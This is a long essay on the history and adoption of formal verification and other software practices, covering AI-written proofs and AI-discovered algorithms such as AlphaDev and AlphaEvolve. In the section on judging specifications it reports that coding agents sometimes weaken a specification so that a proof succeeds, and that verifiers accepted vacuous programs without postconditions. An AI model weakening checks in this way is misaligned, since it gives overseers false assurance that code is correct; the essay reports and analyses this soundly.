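Formal verification aims to prove that a program meets its specification, whereas a programmer who follows the PSP records mistakes in the hope of making fewer. Some of the most eminent computer scientists of the 1960s and 1970s expected such proofs to become normal. They stayed rare, largely because they took experts years to write. AI systems have recently begun to write them.

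### One total, proved

Suppose the theatre's software adds up the prices of the n tickets in an order, numbered from 0 to n − 1:

```
precondition:  n >= 0, and price has n entries

total = 0
i = 0
while i < n
    invariant: 0 <= i <= n, and total is the sum of the first i prices
    total = total + price[i]
    i = i + 1

postcondition: total is the sum of all n prices
```

The precondition is what the rest of the program must guarantee beforehand, and the postcondition is what this piece must deliver. The loop invariant is a statement that holds each time the computer reaches the while line. Before the first pass, i and total are both 0, and the sum of no prices is 0, so the invariant holds. A pass runs only when i is less than n, so price[i] exists. The pass adds that price to total and raises i by 1, so if the invariant held before the pass, total is again the sum of the first i prices.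 When the loop stops, i is no longer less than n. The invariant also states that i is at most n, so i equals n, and total is the sum of all the prices. The loop must stop, because n − i shrinks by 1 on every pass.

The proof covers orders of every size, whereas a test covers one. But it assumes that numbers can grow without limit, and a computer's integers usually cannot. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that the binary search he had written for Java's standard library failed on lists of about a billion entries, because the sum of two positions exceeded the largest integer. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* had included a proof that a version with the same error was correct. A careful programmer would therefore include an upper limit on the total in the precondition.

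### Code, designs and types

A full proof connects the code itself to its specification. In a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), people write the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. In Dafny or Verus (which works on Rust programs), the programmer writes conditions and invariants like those above, and an automatic solver tries to fill in the rest of the proof.

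Engineers use TLA+, a notation created by the American computer scientist Leslie Lamport, to check designs. An engineer describes the states a system can be in and the steps between them, and a program called a model checker examines every state the system can reach. If a booking system could sell the same seat twice because two customers both saw it as free, the checker prints the steps that lead to the double sale. But a check with three customers does not prove that the design is correct for three hundred, and programmers may still write code that departs from the design.

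Type systems prove much less, but they do it automatically. A Java compiler rejects a program that tries to divide a customer's name by two, and a Rust compiler also rejects most programs that could use memory after releasing it. Programmers now get these small proofs by default when they follow the rules of the language, though hardly any of them would call it verification.

### The hopes of Floyd, Hoare and Dijkstra

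In 1967, Robert Floyd published a method for attaching logical statements to the arrows of a flowchart. Two years later, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare turned it into rules for program text. His notation {P} S {Q} means that if P is true before S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. Hoare admitted that proofs would be hard even for very good programmers, but he expected the rising cost of errors to make them worthwhile.

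Dijkstra wanted programmers to develop a program and its proof together. His case against jumps had also rested on reasoning from the program's text. A programmer who writes the ticket loop's invariant first can use it to work out that total has to start at 0 and which price to add next.

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked formal program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to others, simplify it and use the theorem in their own work, finding mistakes along the way, and not because someone has checked a formal derivation. A proof about a payroll program is long, dull and specific to that program, so nobody will read it for pleasure or build on it. Real specifications are also long and change often, and every change could require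 a new proof. They concluded that people could not come to trust program proofs the way they trust mathematical ones.

Dijkstra called an earlier version of the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Lamport answered that whether a theorem follows from its axioms is not a matter for a vote. Proof assistants later made a stronger reply possible, because their kernels check a dull proof as thoroughly as an elegant one. People still have to trust the kernel, but it is short and thousands of users rely on it, so it gets more scrutiny than any single program proof would. The point about specifications remains unanswered, since a kernel cannot check whether a specification describes what anybody wanted.

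### What proofs have cost

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system. By 2009 its developers had proved that its 8,700 lines of C did what the specification required. The proof was 200,000 lines of Isabelle, and the work took 20 person-years, about 11 for the proof and the rest for tools and libraries. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann calculates that this comes to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code.

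CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved correct in Coq. Leroy reported in 2009 that the work had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines, most of them proof. Two years later, researchers at the University of Utah tested eleven C compilers with random programs and found wrong output from every one. But CompCert's errors came from its unverified parts, and the researchers found none in the verified part after six years of computer time. This is good evidence that such a proof removes faults that ordinary testing misses.

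Amazon's cloud division began using TLA+ in 2011 to check designs, which takes less work than writing a full proof. Chris Newcombe and colleagues wrote in 2015 that engineers learned enough in two to three weeks to get useful results. A TLA+ model of Amazon's DynamoDB database revealed three bugs, one of which appeared only after at least 35 steps. Newcombe and colleagues presented TLA+ to other engineers as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" rather than as a formal method, to avoid putting them off. An engineer could try it on one design and show colleagues any bug it found, so it did far better on trialability and observability than a proof that takes years.

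In the 1980s Harlan Mills of IBM developed Cleanroom, a method that relied on team reviews instead of machine-checked proofs. Programmers argued in the reviews that each piece of code met its specification, and were not allowed to run it. A separate group then tested the program on inputs chosen to resemble real use. In a 1987 experiment at the University of Maryland, ten student teams used Cleanroom and five did not. The Cleanroom teams' programs met the requirements more completely, and 81 per cent of their members said they would use the method again. But 86 per cent missed running their code to some extent. Cleanroom had removed a quick reward that unit testing gives programmers. According to Pfleeger, Zelkowitz traced the introduction of Cleanroom and other technologies at a NASA centre, but Cleanroom never became common elsewhere.

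From 1991 the British Ministry of Defence required formal methods for safety-critical software under an interim standard. Pfleeger complains that there was little evidence of how much these methods helped and no agreement on which ones counted as formal. She and Les Hatton had studied a London air-traffic information system developed with formal methods. They found few faults after delivery, but no compelling evidence that formal design alone had produced better code. In the mid-2000s the ministry replaced the requirement with a standard that let contractors argue for safety in other ways.

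### Why use stayed in niches

At seL4's rate, a theatre booking system of 20,000 lines would take 10,000 person-days to verify, or about 45 person-years. The theatre could not easily find people to do the work, since Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. Before they could start, someone would have to specify every rule about refunds, exchanges and cancelled matinees, even though the rules would change next season.

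Most bugs are also tolerable. If a theatre's booking software sells a seat twice, the theatre can apologise and refund one customer. Kleppmann argues that for most systems the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of removing them by proof, and that users, rather than developers, bear much of the cost of bugs. Hoare himself asked in 1996 how software had become so reliable without proof, and gave much of the credit to good management, testing and defensive programming.

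Verification took hold where faults have serious consequences and specifications are stable. Engineers used it for the driverless trains of Paris Métro line 14, which opened in 1998, and later for cryptography, where a short mathematical definition specifies the whole algorithm. But Kleppmann reports that formal methods are uncommon even among engineers who write software for aircraft and medical devices. Adoption therefore looks better if we count only the programmers with the most to gain, but it is still low.

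### Proofs written by AI

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He expected AI to make proofs far cheaper, and he thought AI-written code would increase demand for them because people could skip reviewing code that had been proved correct. Proofs also suit AI, which makes mistakes, because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the AI can try again.

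Language models had already become fairly good at formal verification. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an expert's surprise that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex steps, though it still needed him as a "project manager". *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) asked models to write code with a proof. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes CoCo-Prover, a system that proves existing code correct in Lean. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) moved from single functions to 43 whole repositories with 2,705 specifications.

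| Test | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, September 2025 | Code and proof for small programs | Dafny 82.2%, Verus 44.2%, Lean 26.8% |
| CLEVER and VERINA, October 2026 | Proof for single functions, in Lean | 100% on both |
| Vero, August 2026 | Code and proof for whole repositories, in Lean | 27 of 43 |

The first two rows differ in task as well as date, so the rise in Lean scores somewhat overstates the progress. Yao and colleagues proved all 161 CLEVER problems at a cost of only about 100 dollars, or 62 cents each.

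Whole repositories are harder to verify because their proofs depend on one another. The best agent in the Vero study proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications but left at least one unproved in 16 repositories. Successful runs built up and reused a library of intermediate results. In a few cases, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, slower one that met the same specification. The study used models from before August, and newer ones may do better.

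Experts have used agents for much larger proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines that its developers had not designed for verification. They took 102 days, including building their proof framework, and found 11 bugs. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 for each line of code, ten times seL4's ratio. It covers the compiled program and a detailed model of the processor, but it does not show that every process keeps making progress or that one process cannot spy on another. The two projects proved different things, so the comparison is rough, but two people working for 102 days is a small fraction of the 20 person-years spent on seL4.

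Compiler proofs have sped up too. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how an agent proved one stage of a compiler correct by adapting a related proof that had taken experts several months to write. The published version reports that the new proof took 94.5 hours and about 6,000 lines, and that no person wrote any of it.

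Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the widest industrial effort. Working with the verification company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove properties of 123 open-source libraries that already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Claude proved that, within a model of the processor and operating system, no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed check at 239 entry points. The work took a few weeks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026) and produced 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). The fuzz tests supplied the specifications, so nobody had to write new ones. The proofs would not reveal whether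 a library returns wrong answers without crashing.

### Judging the specification

Nobody will read 180 million lines of proof, so trusting them means trusting the checker. This is the kind of unread verification that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis warned about. Trust in the checker is mostly justified, though Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, points out that Lean's kernel has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a false proof through. A program can also fail in a part that nobody has proved correct. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a compression program that went through 105 million test runs without a memory error in its own code. The tests found two bugs that the proofs did not cover, including one in the Lean runtime, which the program needs to run.

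Weak specifications are a more common danger. Suppose an agent gives the theatre's ticket loop the postcondition "total is at least 0". The checker would accept a program that always returns 0. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing method for generating Dafny programs. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the results on one benchmark, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The method's prompt had not asked for any, so the mistake was to treat the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness. The paper's own system required postconditions tied to a specification, but between 11 and 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

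Agents can also weaken a specification to make a proof succeed, which Yao and colleagues saw most often in general coding agents. Similarly, AI-written design models can fail to match the code they describe. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which AI-written TLA+ models scored nearly 100 per cent on syntax but about 46 per cent on agreement with the real code. For one system, Claude more or less reproduced a specification from a research paper. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but they also welcome the bugs that such models uncover. Those bugs are real even when a flawed specification or model of the code would make a proof unreliable.

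Verification therefore spreads differently from the earlier practices, because a machine carries out the method that people devised. A programmer can ask for a proof without knowing what a loop invariant is. Kleppmann compares this to a compiler, whose output programmers no longer read. The number of verified programs could grow quickly while the number of people who can verify one themselves stays the same. Most of the old knowledge barrier would disappear, but programmers would still need to learn the habit of stating precisely what a program should do and rejecting a specification that is too weak.

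So far, the most impressive proofs come from people who hardly needed to learn that habit. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall plan and many of the specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Adoption among ordinary programmers is harder to see. Lean (2026) had more than 250,000 installations by June, and over 9,000 GitHub repositories depended on it, but many of its users are mathematicians, and installations don't measure use. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, contrasts how fast AI produces software with the lack of proof. His example is a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000 and that nobody had verified.

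Kleppmann expected culture to become the main obstacle once the technology was ready. Two of the older obstacles have already shrunk, since proofs take less work and bugs are less tolerable now that AI can find and exploit them. The difficulty of specification has shrunk least. A programmer can easily see that "total is at least 0" is too weak, but the theatre's refund rules may take as many lines to specify as to program, and somebody has to read the whole specification.

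## What teaching, tools and colleagues contributed

Formal verification stayed rare even though some of the most eminent people in computing advocated it. Version control began as an in-house tool at Bell Laboratories and spread to nearly every programmer. The table compares the seven cases. Three have two rows each because their two parts had very different outcomes.

| Practice | Main promoters | Who bore the cost | Who benefited, and when | Could one person try it? | Did a tool make it the default? | Outcome |
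|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured programming | Academics, IBM | Programmers who had to retrain | Anyone reading the code, within weeks | Yes | Yes, later languages | Absorbed |
| Object orientation | Language designers, consultants | Programmers who had to relearn design | Users of ready-made classes, at once | Yes, in C++ | Yes, Java | Common, with less inheritance |
| Version control | Bell Laboratories, open-source developers, GitHub | Each programmer, a little per change | The programmer and the team, at the first undo or merge | Yes | Largely, hosting sites | Nearly universal |
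| Automated tests | Beck and Gamma, volunteers inside firms | The author of the code, at once | The team, when a later change breaks something | Yes | Yes, servers that block merges | Common but uneven |
| Test-driven development | Beck and other agile advocates | The author, before writing any code | Disputed | Yes | No | Rare |
| Scrum | Consultants, certifying bodies | The team, a few hours per Sprint | Managers and the team, every day | No | Partly, planning software | Common, often diluted |
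| Pair programming | Extreme Programming advocates | Two programmers, all day | Junior partners at once, the team later | With one partner | No | Uncommon |
| CASE tools | Vendors, consultants | The firm, and developers slowed for months | The firm, after a year or more | Hardly | No | Bought, then little used |
| Personal Software Process | Humphrey and his institute | The programmer, at every interruption | The programmer, after several projects | Yes | No | Mostly dropped after the course |
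| Formal verification | Academics | Experts, for years | Users, when a fault does not occur | Designs yes, full proofs hardly | Only in type systems | Niche, now cheaper with AI |

The two testing rows are the closest comparison. Kent Beck recommended both automated tests and writing them first, so his reputation can't explain why only the tests became common. Being able to try a practice alone doesn't explain which ones spread either. Scrum spread even though it needs a whole team, while test-driven development and the Personal Software Process, which a programmer can start without anyone's permission, did not.

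The column on defaults fits the outcomes better, but partly because language designers and hosting companies tend to build in practices that already have a following. Java, for example, made objects compulsory 28 years after Simula 67 introduced classes, when many programmers already wanted them.

### Where programmers get their opinions

Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird (2016), in *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering*, asked about 2,500 Microsoft staff how far they agreed with 16 claims about software, such as that code reviews improve quality, and 564 replied. The researchers also asked each respondent what had shaped their opinions on the two claims they felt most strongly about. Respondents chose personal experience 1,033 times, peers 674 times, mentors or managers 499 times and research papers 257 times. Trade magazines also ranked above research papers.

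Experience led people at the same company to opposite conclusions. Staff working on an operating system tended to think that geographically scattered teams wrote worse code, while staff working on a web service tended to disagree. Each project had about 8,000 developers in about a dozen countries, and the records of both showed that distance had very little effect on code quality.

Respondents' beliefs partly matched the research. They agreed most strongly that code reviews help, which studies have supported since the 1970s. They were almost as sure about coding standards, but Devanbu and colleagues found only one published test of these, and it showed little sign of a benefit. The survey may understate the influence of research, because colleagues' advice can come from papers they have read.

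Personal experience is a particularly poor guide to preventive practices, whose benefits programmers seldom notice.

### A gain for the firm, a loss for the developer

Even a programmer who believes in a practice may have good reason to avoid it. Cynthia Riemenschneider, Bill Hardgrave and Fred Davis studied this in 2002 at a large company that was replacing informal habits with a standard methodology for all its projects. According to the University of Arkansas's *Resistance Is Futile*, 128 developers attended a presentation, trained for six weeks and then received written instructions to start. Six weeks later, they answered questions about whether they intended to follow the methodology.

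Hardgrave, Davis and Riemenschneider (2003), in *Investigating Determinants of Software Developers' Intentions to Follow Methodologies*, found that usefulness had the most influence on whether developers intended to follow a methodology. Social pressure, compatibility with existing work and a company mandate also had significant effects, and the mandate's direct effect was the weakest of the four. They concluded that a mandate alone would not guarantee sustained use. The study covered one organisation and measured intentions, so it can't show who was still following the methodology a year later. Huisman, in *Factors that affect the use and acceptance of systems development methodologies*, also found that compatibility and relative advantage had an effect, as did being able to try a methodology before adopting it and having support from managers and fellow developers.

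Hardgrave pointed out that a methodology can help the firm in the long term without making any individual more productive in the short term. Suppose a programmer spends two hours a week writing design notes that save ten colleagues half an hour each. The firm gains three hours, but a programmer who is paid for their own output loses two. Microsoft's ranking of employees against their teammates had also discouraged them from helping each other. Teaching programmers why the notes matter would not make up for the lost two hours, but paying them for the time would.

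### Schools mostly follow

Employers have long complained that graduates lack everyday skills. In a survey published in 2000, Timothy Lethbridge asked 186 software professionals about 75 topics. They had studied more mathematics, especially calculus, than they used at work, and less about subjects such as project management than they needed. In interviews reported in 2014 by Alex Radermacher, Gursimran Walia and Dean Knudson, 23 managers and recruiters in the United States and Europe said that new graduates often struggled with version control and writing unit tests.

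By then, version control was four decades old. Official lists of topics had included it for some time but allotted it few hours. The 2001 model curriculum from two professional societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, set aside at least three hours for software tools of every kind, and another three for testing and other validation, out of 280 hours of core material. In January 2020, three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology taught a short course called *The Missing Semester of Your CS Education*, which covered version control and other tools that most courses left students to learn by themselves.

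Structured programming is the best evidence that schools led the spread of a new practice. Niklaus Wirth designed the language Pascal partly for teaching, and many universities used it to teach structured code during the 1970s, when most business programmers were still writing COBOL. But the defence contractors that adopted structured programming relied heavily on their own staff to teach it, so graduates were not the only ones who brought it into industry. With object-oriented programming, the American school exam followed the universities, which were responding to languages already in commercial use.

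Teaching also fails to spread a practice that graduates have no occasion to use, as decades of courses on formal verification show. Leo Meyerovich and Ariel Rabkin suspected the same of functional programming, a style that builds programs mainly from functions and avoids changing stored values. They proposed, as a hypothesis to test, that many professionals know about the style but do not use it, so lack of knowledge is not the barrier (InfoQ, 2012).

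Lessons may work better when people can apply them immediately. Murphy-Hill, Smith and colleagues analysed six years of data on the one-page flyers Google posted in its toilets and found that the flyers generally increased use of the tools they described. Universities can't time their lessons to when graduates will need them, but they can make an established practice familiar before graduates start their first job, which saves employers the cost of retraining them.

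### The same warnings at a better time

Facebook found out by accident how much the timing of a warning matters. Its tool Infer is a static analyser, a program that looks for faults in other programs without running them. It uses techniques from formal verification to follow a value through many procedures. Suppose one procedure in the theatre's software looks up a customer's seat and sometimes returns nothing, and another procedure, in a different file, assumes there is always a seat. Infer can warn that the second will crash.

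At first, the static analyser Infer ran every night on all the code of Facebook's Android app. Infer's developers went through the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the engineers who seemed best placed to fix them. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, the fix rate was close to zero, although Infer's developers believed that fewer than 20 per cent of the warnings were false alarms. When they had Infer examine each proposed change and post its warnings as comments in the code review, the fix rate rose to more than 70 per cent. In *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, Peter O'Hearn dates this "stark lesson" to 2014.

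The engineers gave two explanations. First, an engineer who gets a list in the morning has to put aside the current task and work out how other code works, whereas during review the engineer is already thinking about the code in question. Second, the list had to reach the right person, who might have left the company or never worked on that part of the program, whereas a comment on a change goes to the person who just wrote it. Infer therefore aimed to finish in 15 to 20 minutes, because after an hour the review might be over.

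The two deployments differed in more than timing. The nightly run covered the whole app, including old code already in use, while the review version normally reported only faults introduced by the new change. An engineer could reasonably treat a fault that had done no visible harm in a year as less urgent. In the review version, the reviewer could also see the comment, which made it awkward to ignore. The first attempt involved only 20 to 30 issues, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed, but a jump from almost nothing to 70 per cent is too large to attribute to chance.

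A full list of an analyser's findings can be useful to people whose job is to read it. Facebook's security specialists search the complete results of a second analyser, Zoncolan, and pass on the serious ones. Ordinary engineers, however, fixed more than 100,000 problems that Infer reported before the code reached users. They had to change very little about how they worked, because they did not need to learn the logic behind Infer or remember to run it.

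### Watching a colleague work

Programmers can also learn new practices from colleagues while working together. *Peer Interaction Effectively, yet Infrequently, Enables Programmers to Discover New Tools* (Murphy-Hill and Murphy, 2010) describes a programmer who was sharing an editor with a colleague over the internet when some text suddenly moved. He asked what had happened and learned a two-key command that deletes everything up to a matching bracket.

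Such moments were rare. In *How Do Users Discover New Tools in Software Development and Beyond?*, Murphy-Hill, Lee and colleagues report that the 18 programmers in these interviews recalled 36 discoveries before they knew the study's purpose. Of these, 8 came from colleagues and 10 from exploring the software's menus. Yet 12 of the 18 named watching a colleague as one of the most effective ways to find a tool they would use again, because they trusted the colleague and saw the tool solve a real problem. Remote work, deadlines and different editors made it harder to learn this way.

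In a second study, 76 office workers, students and programmers volunteered to keep diaries. The results support the finding that these moments are rare, but not that they are especially effective. They suggest that a colleague recommends an unfamiliar tool about once every two months, and that a person notices one by watching about once every eight months. The programmers in this study ranked exploring the software first. Six weeks later, participants often used 7 of 13 tools they had found by exploring. Of 5 tools that colleagues had recommended, they used 4 occasionally and none often. These numbers are too small to rank the two methods.

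In *Heard It through the Gitvine*, Lamba, Trockman and colleagues (2020) used public repositories for a larger test. They followed the spread of 12 testing and quality tools through npm, the main collection of shared JavaScript packages. Projects often display a badge for each tool on their front page, and version control records when each badge was added. The researchers estimated how the monthly chance of adopting a tool varied with a project's links to earlier adopters.

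Shared contributors were the link between projects that had the strongest effect. In the model, doubling the number of projects that shared contributors with a given project and used CircleCI, a service that runs tests automatically, raised that project's rate of adopting CircleCI by roughly 70 per cent. For Travis CI, the most popular such service, the increase was about 25 per cent. Shared followers, who watched both projects without contributing, made almost no difference for either service.

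Working together therefore seems to matter more than observing, but a shared contributor may not have persuaded anyone. The same person could have installed CircleCI in both projects. Similar projects also attract similar people, who might have chosen the tool independently. Surveys provide some support for peer influence. Lamba and colleagues cite a survey of developers at 14 companies in which being able to see colleagues use security tools was the best predictor of using them.

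A team's existing work limits its choices too. Meyerovich and Rabkin (2013) analysed more than 200,000 projects on the hosting site SourceForge and surveys of up to 13,000 programmers to learn how people choose a programming language. Open-source libraries, existing code and experience strongly influenced the choice, and the language's features were secondary. A programmer may admire a new language and still choose Java because the company's payment code is in Java and three colleagues can help with it.

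### Ada and NASA

The strongest way an organisation can promote a practice is to require it. In the 1970s, US military software was written in more than 450 programming languages and dialects, which made it expensive to maintain. The Department of Defense commissioned a single language, Ada, to replace them, and in 1987 it issued a directive making Ada the standard for its software. In 1990, Congress made Ada a legal requirement wherever it was cost-effective. By 1996, the number of languages in use had reportedly fallen to 37.

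The order largely achieved the department's aims within its own projects, but it did not make Ada popular elsewhere. Commercial programmers mostly chose C and C++, which had more libraries, cheaper tools and more people who knew them. Defence contractors were left with a small market in which to hire Ada programmers and buy tools. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, recommended keeping the requirement only for warfighting software, and in 1997 the department dropped it altogether. Ada is still used in aircraft and railway systems, where its strict checks are most valuable.

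Other mandates had mixed results too. Google's web server team could check each change against its rule on tests, but the British requirement for formal methods was harder to enforce because it was vague.

NASA appointed people to look out for promising technologies, set up collections of information about them and had agents help technical staff use them. According to Pfleeger, Marvin Zelkowitz concluded in 1995 that most successful technology transfer at NASA had happened outside these arrangements. He considered personal contact essential for change. Contact between a technology's developers and its users had worked well in many other organisations, but NASA seldom relied on it.

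NASA's channels may have served a different purpose, since the agency was more used to exporting its own inventions than importing other people's. Zelkowitz's survey of the technologies that had most affected people's work also shows that equipment is much easier to spread than habits. Of 44 respondents, 27 named workstations and personal computers, 17 named graphical interfaces, and only 7 named inspections, in which colleagues formally check one another's work.

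### Fashion and hindsight

A sceptic could argue that most of the table shows organisations copying whatever looks modern, and that the practices that survive seem useful afterwards because everyone has built their work around them. Pfleeger notes that many companies adopted the Capability Maturity Model before anyone had measured its effects, and that teams wrote Java while its standard was still changing.

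The npm study offers some support. When Lamba and colleagues fitted the Bass equation to their data, they found little independent adoption and a lot of imitation. Badges that only displayed a licence or a download count spread much like badges for real tools, and the researchers inferred that complexity is less of a barrier than Rogers thought. But all 12 tools were free and worked with GitHub, so the finding is weak evidence about practices that take months to learn. Badges are also easy for other developers to see, and would spread by imitation whether or not the tools behind them were useful.

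Scrum fits the fashion explanation best. Certificates and job titles rewarded people for adopting the name, and many companies kept the meetings but delayed customer feedback. Fashion also explains why firms bought CASE tools, but not why their developers stopped using them while vendors were still promoting them heavily.

Test-driven development is evidence against the idea that programmers only follow fashion, because famous advocates, popular books and conference talks did not make it common. IBM's customers are stronger evidence. They bought a fashionable package of practices from the most prestigious company in the industry, then kept the walk-throughs and dropped the librarians. People who only follow fashion would have no reason to choose so carefully among the parts. Programmers were similarly selective later, when they kept objects but moved away from deep inheritance.

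Version control is the clearest counterexample to the objection that practices are called useful only in hindsight, after they have spread. Rochkind described its benefits in 1975, after projects at Bell Laboratories had tried it and decades before most programmers used it. Its use also kept growing after it was no longer new, so it was not just a fashion. By contrast, formal verification still had few users, although tests of CompCert gave good evidence of its benefits.

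## What programmers have taken from AI-made algorithms and code so far

People devised every practice compared so far, including formal verification, although AI systems now write many of the proofs. AI systems have also begun to produce their own results that programmers can adopt. Most of these are algorithms, which a programmer can run without learning anything from them.

### Practices, algorithms and ways of working

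Discussions of what programmers learn from AI often mix up practices that people devise for using AI, algorithms that AI finds, and ways of working that AI devises for people.

Practices for using AI are easy to document. Many teams keep an instruction file in their repository, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads before it starts. For the theatre's software, the file might give the command that runs the tests and forbid changes to the payment code. Universities teach similar habits. Brown University's *Return to Moravia* (2026), a programming assignment, has students ask Claude to translate a program they wrote earlier into Lean, as a first step towards proving it correct. It advises students to tell Claude that they are novices and to ask it to stay close to their code and avoid Lean's large mathematics library, so that they can follow the result.

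In specification-first prompting, a developer writes a precise description and has an AI system derive the code from it. Metadata's blog post *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026) points out that this weakens a check. When people write the specification and the code separately, a disagreement between the two reveals a mistake. Code derived from a specification almost always agrees with it, so the code repeats any error in the specification. The post recommends PICK, a tool from Brown that shows the user concrete cases on which several possible specifications differ. For the theatre's booking fee, the user might have to decide whether the fee applies to an order of exactly 50.

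Some algorithms found by AI are well documented, but nobody seems to have documented a way of working that an AI system devised and programmers then adopted. The closest candidates are techniques in AI-made algorithms that people could reuse elsewhere, and habits of style they might pick up from AI-written code.

### One instruction fewer

Sorting programs usually split a long list into very short ones, so a routine that sorts three to five numbers may run thousands of times during a single sort. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaDev searched for better versions of these routines by playing a game. Each move added one processor instruction to a program. The game then ran the program on test lists and rewarded correct results and short or fast code.

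In the three-number case, suppose the numbers are in A, B and C, and an earlier step has already made sure that B is no larger than C. In simplified form, the standard routine continues:

```
t = the smaller of A and C
C = the larger of A and C
A = t
if t >= B
    A = B
    B = t
```

With 5, 2 and 7, t becomes 5 and C stays 7. Because 5 is larger than 2, A becomes 2 and B becomes 5, which gives 2, 5, 7.

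AlphaDev left out the line "A = t". If t is at least B, the program overwrites A next, so the copy has no effect. If t is less than B, it is also less than C, because C is at least as large as B. Then t must have come from A, which already holds the right number.

| Numbers to sort | Instructions, best human routine | Instructions, AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 18 | 17 |
| Exactly 4 | 28 | 28 |
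| Exactly 5 | 46 | 42 |
| Up to 4 | 66 | 37 |

The team wanted to add the routines for exactly three, four and five numbers to the standard C++ library of LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler software. The routines used instructions that work on only one family of processors, so the team worked out their logic and rewrote it in C++, which compilers can translate for other processors. For five numbers, they chose a version with 43 instructions over the shortest one because it produced more efficient C++.

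AlphaDev's routines made LLVM's sorting up to 70 per cent faster for five numbers and about 1.7 per cent faster for more than 250,000. Removing one instruction in 18 cannot explain a 70 per cent gain. Mankowitz and colleagues also credit the absence of branches, which are points where the processor has to guess which instruction comes next. The best human-written routines for exactly three, four and five numbers had no branches either, so LLVM could probably have had much of the gain without AlphaDev.

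LLVM accepted the change in 2022, and its March 2024 release still contained the shortened step. The routines have probably remained since then, because working code stays in a library until somebody has a reason to replace it. Few programmers would notice if they disappeared, since anyone who sorts a list in C++ writes the same line as before and gets the new routines with the next update.

A few specialists could learn more from AlphaDev's code. The shortcut also works inside sorting routines of other sizes. In July 2023 the programmer Cassio Neri replied with a note called *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. The routine for up to four numbers contains a more general idea. The human version checks how many numbers there are and calls a separate routine for each case. If there are more than two, AlphaDev's version sorts the first three, then inserts the fourth if there is one. The change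 to LLVM did not include this routine.

### Rules that engineers could read

AlphaDev wrote instructions that its makers had to decipher, but its successor, AlphaEvolve, writes in ordinary programming languages. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), engineers supply a starting program and a second program that scores any version of it. Language models propose changes, the scoring program tests each new version, and a database stores the results. The most promising versions go into the prompts for the next round. The system combines a fast model that generates many suggestions with a slower, stronger model that generates better ones.

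One of the first uses was in Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine with free processors but no free memory cannot take another job, so its processors stand idle. AlphaEvolve found a rule for ranking the machines that could take a job, which Google printed in the accompanying white paper:

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 10 processors and 10 gigabytes free, c is 0.2, m is 0.8 and the score is −5.25. The job therefore goes to the first machine, which still has 2 processors and 8 gigabytes free for another job. The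 second machine would have had 8 processors free but only 2 gigabytes of memory.

By May 2025 the rule had been running for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity. An engineer can check the rule by hand, predict how it will handle an unusual job and correct it when it fails. Google DeepMind lists these properties among the rule's advantages, along with ease of deployment.

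*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) used AlphaEvolve to write a new rule for when the LLVM compiler should inline a procedure call. Inlining replaces the call with a copy of the procedure's code. This can make a program smaller or larger, so the compiler has to decide separately for each call. After a day and a half, AlphaEvolve had produced a rule that made Google's search software 5.23 per cent smaller than the human-written rule did. The new rule was 143 lines long, compared with 2,115 for the human-written one, and included comments explaining its choices.

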